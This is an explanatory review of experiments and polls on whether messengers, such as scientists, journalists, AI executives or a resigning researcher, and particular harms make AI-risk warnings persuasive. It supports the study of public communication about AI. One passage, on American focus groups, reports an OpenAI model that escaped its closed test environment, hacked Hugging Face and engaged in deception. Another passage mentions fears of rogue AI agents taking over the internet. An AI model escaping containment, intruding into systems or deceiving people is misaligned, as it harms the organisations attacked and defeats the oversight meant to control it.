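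The scientist's version of the message was no more persuasive than the journalist's, even though participants trusted scientists much more than the news media. Before the experiment, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from the news media at 47. The other groups gave similar ratings.

People who read the bad news, about electricity and carbon emissions, also rated AI's effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did. Without statistical adjustments for differences between participants, the drop was 7.7 points, which is still statistically significant. They also rated AI's effects on their own lives and work about 6 points lower, but neither difference is significant without the adjustments. The good news did not significantly change any of the three ratings.

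Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the bad news, from an average of 41.7 in the control group. This increase was less than a fifth as large as the change in beliefs about the environment. It is statistically significant only because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted an increase and tested only for that. A test for a change in either direction gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

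The effect on beliefs might be smaller in the wider public, where more people already expect harm. The control group thought AI would be slightly good for the environment, averaging 8.5 points. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a national poll, nearly twice as many Americans said AI would do more to hurt the environment as said it would do more to help.

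### One significant result in 28

The messenger made a statistically significant difference to one outcome, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge over an ordinary one. A positive message increased that preference by 16.8 points when it came from scientists and by 7.7 points when it came from the news. The p-value for this gap of about 9 points is 0.036, which means that if the messenger made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one comparison in 28.

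The study happens to contain 28 such comparisons, because Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes and could compare the messengers on each of them twice, once for good news and once for bad. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce an average of

$$28\times 0.05=1.4$$

significant results, and they found one.

The fridge also wasn't part of the preregistered hypothesis about messengers, which covered only the five main outcomes, and the only appliance among those was the thermostat. After good news, participants rated all four appliances in the survey 2 to 9 points higher when the message came from a scientist. Scientists may be more persuasive about energy-saving appliances, but because the same people rated all four, a chance difference between the groups could also have shifted all the ratings together.

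The paper's discussion states that the messenger "generally did impact" the effects of the news, but the abstract and results make clear that the word "not" is missing after "did".

### How large a difference the study could have missed

The published tables give a standard error for each messenger compared with the control group, but not for the gap between the two messengers. Readers can work it out. Let *c*, *s* and *n* be the squared standard errors of the average ratings in the control group, the scientist's group and the news group. For bad news and beliefs about the environment, the tables give a standard error of 3.79 for the scientist against the control group, 3.83 for the news against the control group, and 3.29 for both bad-news groups together against the control group. Squaring these gives

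$$c+s=14.4,\qquad c+n=14.7,\qquad c+\frac{s+n}{4}=10.8,$$

and therefore

$$s+n=2(14.4+14.7)-4(10.8)=15.0.$$

The standard error of the gap is the square root of 15.0, or about 3.9 points. The same method gives a p-value of 0.036 for the fridge, which matches the published figure.

The table applies this method to five outcomes. A positive difference means that the average rating was higher after the scientist's version.

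| Outcome | Bad news from a scientist | Bad news from a journalist | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 | +2 | ±8 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 | +1 | ±7 |
| Support for regulating AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 | +4 | ±6 |
| Support for subsidizing AI heating and cooling systems | −4.5 | −8.1 | +4 | ±7 |
| Expected future use of chatbots | −9.4 | −9.2 | 0 | ±5 |

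Brodeur and colleagues would have needed a true gap of about 11 points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in beliefs about the environment. That is more than a third of the effect of the bad news. They would usually have missed a gap of 5 points. When the good and bad news are combined, which gives a more precise estimate, the journalist was on average about 1 point more persuasive than the scientist, give or take 5, while the news moved beliefs by about 25 points. The choice of messenger is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on these beliefs.

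The result for regulation is much less informative, and it gives campaigners for regulation almost no basis for choosing between quoting a scientist and quoting a newspaper. The scientist's version raised support by more than twice as much as the journalist's, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, and the bad news overall raised support by just 5.4 points.

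### Two ordinary messengers

The journalist versions of the message named no reporter or outlet, citing only "a recent news article" and what "the news notes." The articles behind those texts also reported scientists' findings, so Brodeur and colleagues in effect compared scientists speaking for themselves with scientists quoted in the news. Readers had good reason to believe both.

Neither the scientist nor the journalist stood to gain from the reader's agreement, unlike the head of an AI company who warns about AI. Neither belonged to a political party, and people expect to hear from both on this subject. The experiment does not show what happens when a messenger is unexpected or partisan, or has a conflict of interest.

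The subject of the warning probably mattered too. A reader can accept that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland without thinking much about who supplied the figure. There is no comparable measurement for extinction risk, so the reader has to rely more on the speaker's judgment, and the choice of messenger may matter more.

Opposite reactions could also cancel out in the averages. People who trust scientists but not newspapers may have responded more to the scientist, and people who feel the reverse may have responded more to the news. Brodeur and colleagues asked about both kinds of trust and preregistered an analysis of how the effects varied with them, but left that analysis for future work.

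### Generals, party leaders and neighbors

Climate researchers have tested a wider range of messengers. In July 2018, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 Americans an appeal for cleaner energy (*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, 2019). It warned that climate change threatened either the environment or national security. The appeal was attributed to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, or "some groups."

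Climate scientists did no better than "some groups" when they warned about the environment, their own field. When they warned about national security, they did worse, making readers less likely to believe that climate change was happening and less supportive of renewable energy laws. Military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a security threat, whichever warning they gave, but didn't increase support for those laws.

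The messenger's effect differed by party. Republicans who read the environmental warning attributed to Republican leaders rated the threat to the environment half a point higher, on a five-point scale, than Republicans who read it attributed to "some groups." When the same warning came from Democratic leaders, Republicans became more likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax. Democrats hardly responded to any messenger, probably because most of them already agreed with the appeal.

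These party results are less reliable than they look. In the tables for Democrats and Republicans, 24 of the 112 estimates carry an asterisk for significance. But Bolsen and colleagues gave an asterisk to any estimate with a one-tailed p-value below 0.10, whether positive or negative. By that standard, chance alone would produce asterisks on 20 percent of the estimates, or about 22. Only about 55 Republicans read each version, so the estimates of even sizable effects are imprecise.

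Hafner, Elmes and Read (2017) found no messenger effect in *Exploring the Role of Messenger Effects and Feedback Frames*. They asked 493 British adults to imagine replacing their heating with either a £1,200 gas boiler or a £4,000 heat pump. Participants learned the advantages of the heat pump from a neighbor, a government leaflet, their energy supplier, a representative of the consumer organization Which?, or an unnamed source. People thought the Which? representative was more trustworthy and knowledgeable than the unnamed source, but they were no more likely to choose the heat pump after hearing from the representative.

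The content did affect their choice. Of the people who read that the heat pump would cut bills by a third, 53 percent chose it, compared with 39 percent of those who read that it would cut carbon emissions by a third. However, the experiment tested content more precisely than messengers, because nearly 250 people read each of the two versions of the content, but only about 100 people were assigned to each messenger. The margin of error for a comparison of two messengers was about 14 percentage points, as large as the effect of the content. Hafner and colleagues could easily have missed a messenger effect half that size.

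Palm and colleagues' larger experiment on personal behavior also had the same main result whether or not the text named a "climate scientist" as its source. Across these studies, naming a scientist as the source adds little to the effect of a climate message that already contains an argument.

### Human and AI authors

The most precise null result comes from an experiment on AI as a source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had an AI model write arguments for four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one of these arguments. The researchers told a third of the readers that an expert AI model had written the text and another third that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

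On average, the arguments raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI label reduced this effect by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. Gallegos and colleagues measured each person's support before and after reading, which removes much of the variation between people and makes small differences easier to detect. They can rule out that the AI label reduced the effect by much more than 3 points, or about 30 percent.

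About 95 percent of participants shown the AI label believed an AI had written the text, and 89 percent of those shown the human label believed a human had. When the researchers removed those who didn't believe their label, the gap grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance. The AI label also reduced persuasion by 3.1 points among older people, the only subgroup in which it had a clear effect. People may therefore have a small preference for human authors.

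However, both labels described the author as an expert, and neither suggested a motive. As in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, both sources were respectable, and readers could judge the argument for themselves.

### When the source matters

The elaboration likelihood model is psychologists' standard explanation for these null results. According to this model, people who are motivated to think about a message judge it mainly by its arguments, while people who aren't motivated rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Hafner and colleagues cite a 1993 review by Wilson and Sherrell that covered 250 studies of messengers. In the 12 studies that deliberately varied how much reason people had to pay attention to the message, the messenger had a significant effect only when people had little reason to do so. A later review by Kumkale and others found that messengers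 matter mainly when people have no existing opinion and don't need to form one from the message.

One of the older experiments that Hafner and colleagues describe fits this explanation well. Crisci and Kassinove (1973) had a psychologist recommend a book to parents, and more parents followed the advice when the psychologist was "Dr." than when he was "Mr." The parents had little argument to weigh, so the title counted for more.

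Survey experiments encourage careful reading. Brodeur and colleagues paid people to read a full paragraph and then asked them what it said and who the source was. Someone who scrolls past a headline thinks about it much less, and may notice little beyond who is speaking. The messenger could therefore matter more on a phone than in a survey. It could also matter more for very short warnings, such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which gives readers little to judge it by except the signatures.

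Gallegos and colleagues' experiment partly supports this account. They chose policies that few people had strong opinions about, which should have made the labels matter more, but they also gave readers detailed arguments. If the account is right, the arguments made the labels unimportant.

But people who pay close attention can still be influenced by the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

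That version reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 points. In the control group, 34 percent of people completely abandoned their original belief, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest version. Those who saw it also wrote more than the control group and argued harder, which suggests they weren't using the supposed bias as an excuse to stop thinking. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the message led people to defend their party's side, which takes effort.

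A warning about motives can have a similar effect without mentioning a party. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning reduced a chatbot's effect on people's political attitudes by 48 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

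Gallegos and colleagues' labels identified only what kind of author had written the text, whereas these warnings gave people a reason to distrust the author. That probably explains much of the difference in results. But the warnings were longer and more prominent than a label. Orchinik and Rand also told people that the chatbot's information might be inaccurate or one-sided, so some of the resistance may have come from doubts about the content. Both experiments tested ways to make a source less persuasive, so neither shows that a better messenger can make a message more persuasive than an ordinary messenger can.

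Most of the evidence that a messenger can help is about political parties. Bolsen and colleagues' own results are weak on this point, but they cite two 2018 experiments that support it. In one, by Benegal and Scruggs, a message from Republican senators made Republicans more likely to accept that humans cause climate change. In the other, by Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman, Republicans supported a climate proposal more when leading Republicans endorsed it. A politician who argues against the party's usual position may seem more sincere because doing so is politically risky.

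The parties don't yet have clear positions of this kind on AI. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation had the largest share answering "about the same," at 24 percent. But opinions of some AI companies have begun to divide by party. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. If attitudes to AI itself divide in the same way, a messenger's party could soon matter far more than whether the messenger is a scientist or a journalist.

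## Warnings from the people who build AI

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

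Five days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could be able to take over the internet (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed with him. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had already named AI companies as a source of risk, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

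The scientists and journalists in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment had nothing obvious to gain from being believed. But Amodei and Altman were both preparing to take their companies public, and Anthropic's valuation could reportedly approach $2 trillion. This financial stake could make their warnings more or less convincing. Only one experiment appears to have randomized whether a warning was attributed to AI companies, and its published record contains no results. The rest of the evidence is indirect, coming from focus groups, polls and experiments on other subjects.

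### What the speaker stands to gain

In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In their experiments, a criminal who argued for stronger courts could be at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed an explanation based on listeners' expectations. Listeners expect speakers to say what suits their background and audience, so when a speaker says something else, they conclude that the facts must have led the speaker to say it.

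On this account, an AI executive's warning that AI could kill everyone should be very convincing if it goes against the executive's interest, as a carmaker's warning about its own brakes would. It does so only if danger is bad for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that calling AI dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money even though it frightens consumers. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected to Amodei's September essay on similar grounds, saying it made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

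Both predictions assume that readers judge a warning by how it affects the speaker's interests. They should believe it more if they think it hurts those interests, and less if they take it for an advertisement. Amodei's call could support either reading. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which is a burden on Anthropic. The company's policy chief then asked for a law that could block unsafe models, which a suspicious reader might see as a way to hold back competitors.

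Eagly and colleagues also distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. A speaker may have a one-sided view of the facts, or may know the facts and misreport them. Coxon's resignation largely answered the second doubt, since he no longer had an employer to promote. It did less to answer the first. He had spent three years among people who expect AI to become enormously powerful, so a reader could think he was honest but wrong.

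The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted on September 13–15. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. Neither answer fits people who think AI leaders both believe their warnings and profit from them. The quarter who suspect marketing could still be hard to persuade. In the chatbot experiments by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Orchinik and Rand, giving people a reason to distrust the source reduced its influence by a quarter to a half.

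*Values in environmental research* describes two newer experiments in which scientists told the public what they valued. Stating values may have made the scientists less credible, and there was some evidence that the effect depended on whether their conclusions ran against those values. This is relevant to executives who praise AI before they warn about it, as Amodei did in September according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His praise makes the warning more surprising but also reminds readers which side he is on.

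### Company warnings in an experiment and in focus groups

The one experiment with AI companies as a source took place in China in April 2026. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) had 635 adults look for 40 seconds at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk from AI. Zhang varied whether the risk was visible or invisible and attributed the post to one of six sources: AI companies, scientists, governments, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Participants then rated the information's credibility, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and science.

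Zhang has published the data and design, so other researchers can work out the results. They will be able to detect only large differences between sources. With about 106 people per source, and for an outcome measured once, such as credibility or fear, the smallest difference that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting is about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{106}}\approx 0.38 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

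That is nearly twice the effect Brodeur and colleagues designed their study to detect. A post from "AI companies" is also a poor substitute for one from Amodei or Coxon, whose personal stakes readers can judge.

In the first round of its American focus groups, in July 2026, Engagious tested a script that gave warnings from the AI executives Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. The firm reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August round, it replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the firm judged that the story had a sizable persuasive effect.

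The comparison between the two scripts doesn't show that executives make poor messengers. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the scripts, and it made other changes between rounds, including an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction. The first script also gave people little to go on except the executives' word, while the second described an event. A script that relied on a professor's word might have done just as badly against the second one. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident in his September essay, so its readers got both an executive's warning and the event.

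Polls about trust reveal little about whether people believe AI developers' warnings. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five trusted nobody. Others trusted sources including university and nonprofit researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists. People who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is one reason for caution, but the larger problem is that trusting someone's guidance is different from believing their warnings. Someone who doubts OpenAI's assurances that a model is safe might still believe a warning from the company that the model is dangerous.

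### Climate advisers with large carbon footprints

A developer who warns about AI while building it resembles a climate researcher who tells people to fly less but still flies. In two large online surveys published in 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had participants read about a researcher who advised them to fly less, save energy at home and use public transportation. The descriptions gave the researcher carbon footprints of different sizes. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and made participants less inclined to save energy themselves, even among people who thought climate change was important.

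If people judge AI developers the same way, halting Anthropic's work on more powerful models would make Amodei more convincing. But the researcher in those surveys asked readers to make sacrifices the researcher had not made, which readers may have resented, whereas Amodei was asking for limits on his own industry. This difference may not help him much, because Attari, Krantz and Weber reported in 2019 that a large carbon footprint also reduced support for public policies the researcher recommended.

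Developers have an excuse that climate researchers who fly frequently do not. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise get ahead. Some readers may find this reasonable and forgive the contradiction, while others may take it as a sign that the warning isn't serious. No one appears to have tested how readers respond to this excuse.

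Readers are also more likely to know about the contradiction in Amodei's case. Attari and colleagues had to tell participants about the researcher's footprint, which most audiences would never hear about unless a critic raised it. *The Need for Sustainability, Equity, and International Exchange* raises the same concern about environmental psychologists who fly to conferences. Reporters quote Amodei because he builds AI, so nobody has to expose that fact. Any penalty for hypocrisy probably already affects how people respond to his warnings.

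In the 2019 study, researchers who had cut their own emissions lost much less credibility than those who had not. Leaving an AI company is a similar but more public change of behavior. On this evidence, Coxon should be more persuasive than a colleague who shares his fears but stays. The colleague may still have an advantage, because he can report what is happening inside the company now.

### Scientists who campaign

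A researcher who resigns and then campaigns for a policy risks looking like an activist instead of an expert. Scientists have argued for years about whether advocacy reduces public trust in them, but *Controversy matters* describes both sides as relying more on assumption and anecdote than on evidence.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. Participants found the scientist less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants did not reduce his credibility, and none of the statements affected trust in climate scientists as a group.

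The experiment suggests that someone in Coxon's position can campaign with fairly little risk to their credibility, but that the choice of policy matters. A call to slow AI down seems closer to the emissions limit than to the nuclear plants, since 48 percent of Americans in the September poll wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue. A less popular demand might hurt their credibility more. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) summarizes another experiment, in which climate scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns but not when they recommended regulation and mandates.

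Thürmer and colleagues studied scientists who go beyond policy statements and protest. In their first study, 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and shared findings with the media. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The second study compared a scientist who committed civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. The 636 participants again thought less of the activist, and this time they also trusted the activist's field less.

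These effects were small. Thürmer and colleagues planned their second study around the effect in their first, which was 0.15 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people rated the activist lower than the other scientist and 44 percent rated the activist higher. Participants also saw the two profiles one after the other, which made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a newspaper.

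The benefits of protest are uncertain too. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. Some versions mentioned no scientist, some said an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and some said the scientist had joined it. Neither form of involvement reduced support for drilling. Readers found the scientist no less credible for joining the protest than for endorsing it, but no version described a scientist who stayed out, so the experiment can't show whether getting involved at all lowers credibility. Thürmer and colleagues also cite a study in which college students worried more about climate change after reading an article by an activist scientist, and more still if police had arrested the scientist. Most of those students already leaned left and supported environmental action.

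In all these experiments, the scientist was an outside observer of the problem. None tested a warning from someone who, like Coxon, had worked on the technology he now warns about. The studies also measured only public opinion, but climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* worried most about losing the trust of other scientists. A former AI researcher might need that trust to keep being treated as an expert.

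### Trust in AI scientists and political ideology

AI researchers start with less trust than the climate scientists in these experiments. In surveys by Walter and colleagues, AI scientists' 2025 ratings on a five-point scale were below climate scientists' 2023 ratings by 0.65 points for trustworthiness and 0.52 points for being unbiased. But people thought the two groups were equally good at catching mistakes and expected about as much personal benefit from AI science as from climate science. They seem to doubt AI scientists' motives and caution more than the value of their work.

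Political ideology had much less influence on the ratings of AI scientists. The table compares liberals' and conservatives' average scores across all 13 questions. It also shows how much of the variation between people a statistical model could predict from ideology alone.

| Rating | Date | Liberals minus conservatives | Variation predicted by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | November 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
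| Scientists in general | February 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI scientists | February 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI scientists | February 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

Liberals gave every group higher ratings than conservatives did, but the gap was about a fifth as large for AI scientists as for climate scientists. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science but not of AI research. A warning from an AI scientist may therefore divide Americans less than one from a climate scientist, so climate results, especially those that differ by party, may not apply to AI.

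The low ratings are harder to apply to warnings. AI scientists' lowest score was for avoiding unintended consequences. Someone who rates them low on this already partly agrees with Coxon, and may believe an AI scientist who admits the danger while distrusting one who denies it. Respondents may also take "AI scientists" to mean university professors rather than Altman or Musk, whom people probably judge more by their companies and politics.

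The ratings are almost two years old, and politicians have since taken sides on the warnings. In September 2026, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, The Times of Israel reported. Even so, 60 percent of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Harris voters.

### Why the September poll can't show that the warnings worked

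The Politico poll began the day after Amodei published his essay, and 63 percent of all respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the results to mean that most of the public believed what AI leaders were saying. The poll shows that many people shared the leaders' concern, but it doesn't show where that concern came from.

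Many of them were probably concerned already. In a poll covered by Android Central before the September warnings, 53 percent of Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters said in late May and early June that extinction from AI was likely. Subtracting either figure from 63 percent would not give the effect of the warnings, because the three polls asked different questions, and a person who thinks extinction is unlikely can reasonably call it a moderate risk.

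Repeating a question in August and September would have had the same problem as the polls around the 2023 statement, because news of the Hugging Face attack was spreading during those weeks. Executives may also speak up because the public is alarmed. Berkowitz describes public and congressional outrage that was already surging when Amodei published his essay.

Comparing people who thought the leaders were sincere with people who suspected marketing wouldn't help much. If the first group were more worried, the leaders might have persuaded them, but people who already feared AI would also be more inclined to think someone who shared their fear was sincere.

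If the pollsters had shown a passage from Amodei's essay to a random half of respondents, they would have measured the passage's effect with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. They could also have randomly attributed the passage to a chief executive, a researcher who had resigned or a university professor. Adding a line about Anthropic's planned share sale to half of the versions attributed to the executive would have shown how much people discount a warning when they know what the speaker could gain.

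## Which harms make people willing to act

The September poll measured how many Americans feared AI, but people don't always act on their fears. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 American adults compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to study which warnings would get people to act. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children came second. Those about weapons of mass destruction finished in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about extinction came last.

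In the paper's detailed results, extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. According to the abstract, however, it did worst in every group.

The researchers work for three organizations: the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public pressure for AI safeguards; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper is partly a campaign plan. It names the groups of people who would be easiest to recruit, and it presents the message test as confirmation of an argument the researchers had already made from psychology and polls. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to do badly. They did have a reason to want at least one theme to do well.

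### Ranking messages by wins and losses

Trippenbach and colleagues used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and participants picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. Each person answered 15 such questions. A simple way to score a message is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{times picked as most compelling}-\text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

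Suppose 100 people see the same four messages once. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

People in a MaxDiff survey have to choose some harms over others, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every harm highly. People make the same kind of choice when they decide which campaign to spend a Saturday on.

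But a message with a low score can still persuade people. For example, the jobs message might raise readers' willingness to sign a petition by 12 points on a 100-point scale, the children message by 11, the weapons message by 10 and the extinction message by 9. If people could sense these differences perfectly, everyone would pick jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. Extinction would get the lowest possible score, −1, despite raising willingness by 9 points. The scores would be the same if the effects were 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Each question produces one "most compelling" pick and one "least compelling" pick, so the scores add up to zero however good or bad the messages are.

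Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure people's willingness to act before and after reading a message, so they had no baseline for comparison. Instead, they asked people which messages were compelling, and those judgments may be wrong.

The sample was large enough to rank these particular messages. Each one appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all, which gives a typical score a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ranking of themes is less certain because each theme's score rests on only three messages. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, mental health averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Three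 different messages about extinction might also have scored quite differently.

### Why extinction might lose

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail partly because people push away reminders of their own death. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic. Their third explanation is that people respond more to information they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to AI.

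The explanation about death fits Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence poorly. Weapons of mass destruction kill people too, and messages about them did better than messages about extinction. The stories they consider most gripping are about teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth doesn't explain much either, because messages about jobs ranked first even though many predictions of mass unemployment also depend on AI improving quickly.

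Personal connection is a better explanation. It helps explain a possible counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that the researchers credit with influencing public opinion. They argue that nuclear war wasn't remote from viewers' experience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, extinction warnings could become more compelling once people have seen an AI system do serious damage on its own.

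### A trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab designed its trial around what its funding proposal on Manifund called a "mobilization gap": most people worry about AI and support stronger regulation, but few join campaigns or protests. The lab planned to compare eight conditions in the United States and Britain. The preregistered trial it ran in March 2026 was larger but covered only Britain, testing 11 arguments about different harms with 3,467 adults.

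AI's environmental effects did the most to make people willing to act and extinction did the least, according to an article by the lab that Transcend Media Service republished as *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026). On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
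| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Date | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Choose the most and least compelling messages | Read about AI harms and report willingness to act |
| First place | Jobs | Environmental harm |
| Jobs | 1st of 6 themes | 58 out of 100 |
| Extinction | 6th of 6 themes | 14 out of 100, last of 11 |

Extinction came last in two countries and under two quite different methods, so a quirk of MaxDiff can't fully explain this. The results for jobs differ but may not conflict, because Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include an environmental theme, which might have ranked above jobs.

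The extinction argument's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act after reading it, and the index doesn't show how large any of the effects were. Even if zero on the index means no effect, the scores would be the same whether the environmental argument had raised willingness by 14 points on a 100-point scale and the extinction argument by 2, or by only 1.4 and 0.2 points. A campaign group would care a great deal about a 12-point gap between the arguments but hardly at all about a gap of 1.2 points.

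As in the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst messages. If each participant read one argument and the lab divided people equally, about 315 people read each argument. With a standard deviation of 25 points, eleven equally effective arguments would typically show a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest average scores. Unless the actual gap is clearly larger than that, it is weak evidence that some arguments work better than others.

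By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which argument produced the most signatures. With 315 readers per argument and about a quarter of them signing, the signing rates for two arguments would need to differ by about 7 percentage points for the gap to exceed its margin of error.

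### Concern without action

People can be equally concerned about two harms and respond to them very differently. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people worry about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs. Yet the two subjects finished at opposite ends of the MaxDiff ranking.

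Social Change Lab found that people mention job losses more than any other harm when unprompted, yet reading about job losses increased their willingness to act much less than reading about the environment did. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues held in the United States suggest a reason. Participants cared about their jobs but rarely thought of the threat as something to take to a politician. They often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Someone who responds to a warning about AI by retraining has acted on it, but not in a way that helps a campaign for regulation.

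Autonomous weapons may be another harm that frightens people more than it makes them willing to act. Social Change Lab found that these weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harm ranked first for willingness to act, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a protest in London in February 2026.

The lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between harms because the lab assigned which harm people read about, such as data centers, but not how angry they felt. People who already wanted to campaign against technology companies may have been angrier to begin with. To test whether anger causes action, researchers could describe the same harm as an accident in one version and as the result of a company's decision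 to save money in another.

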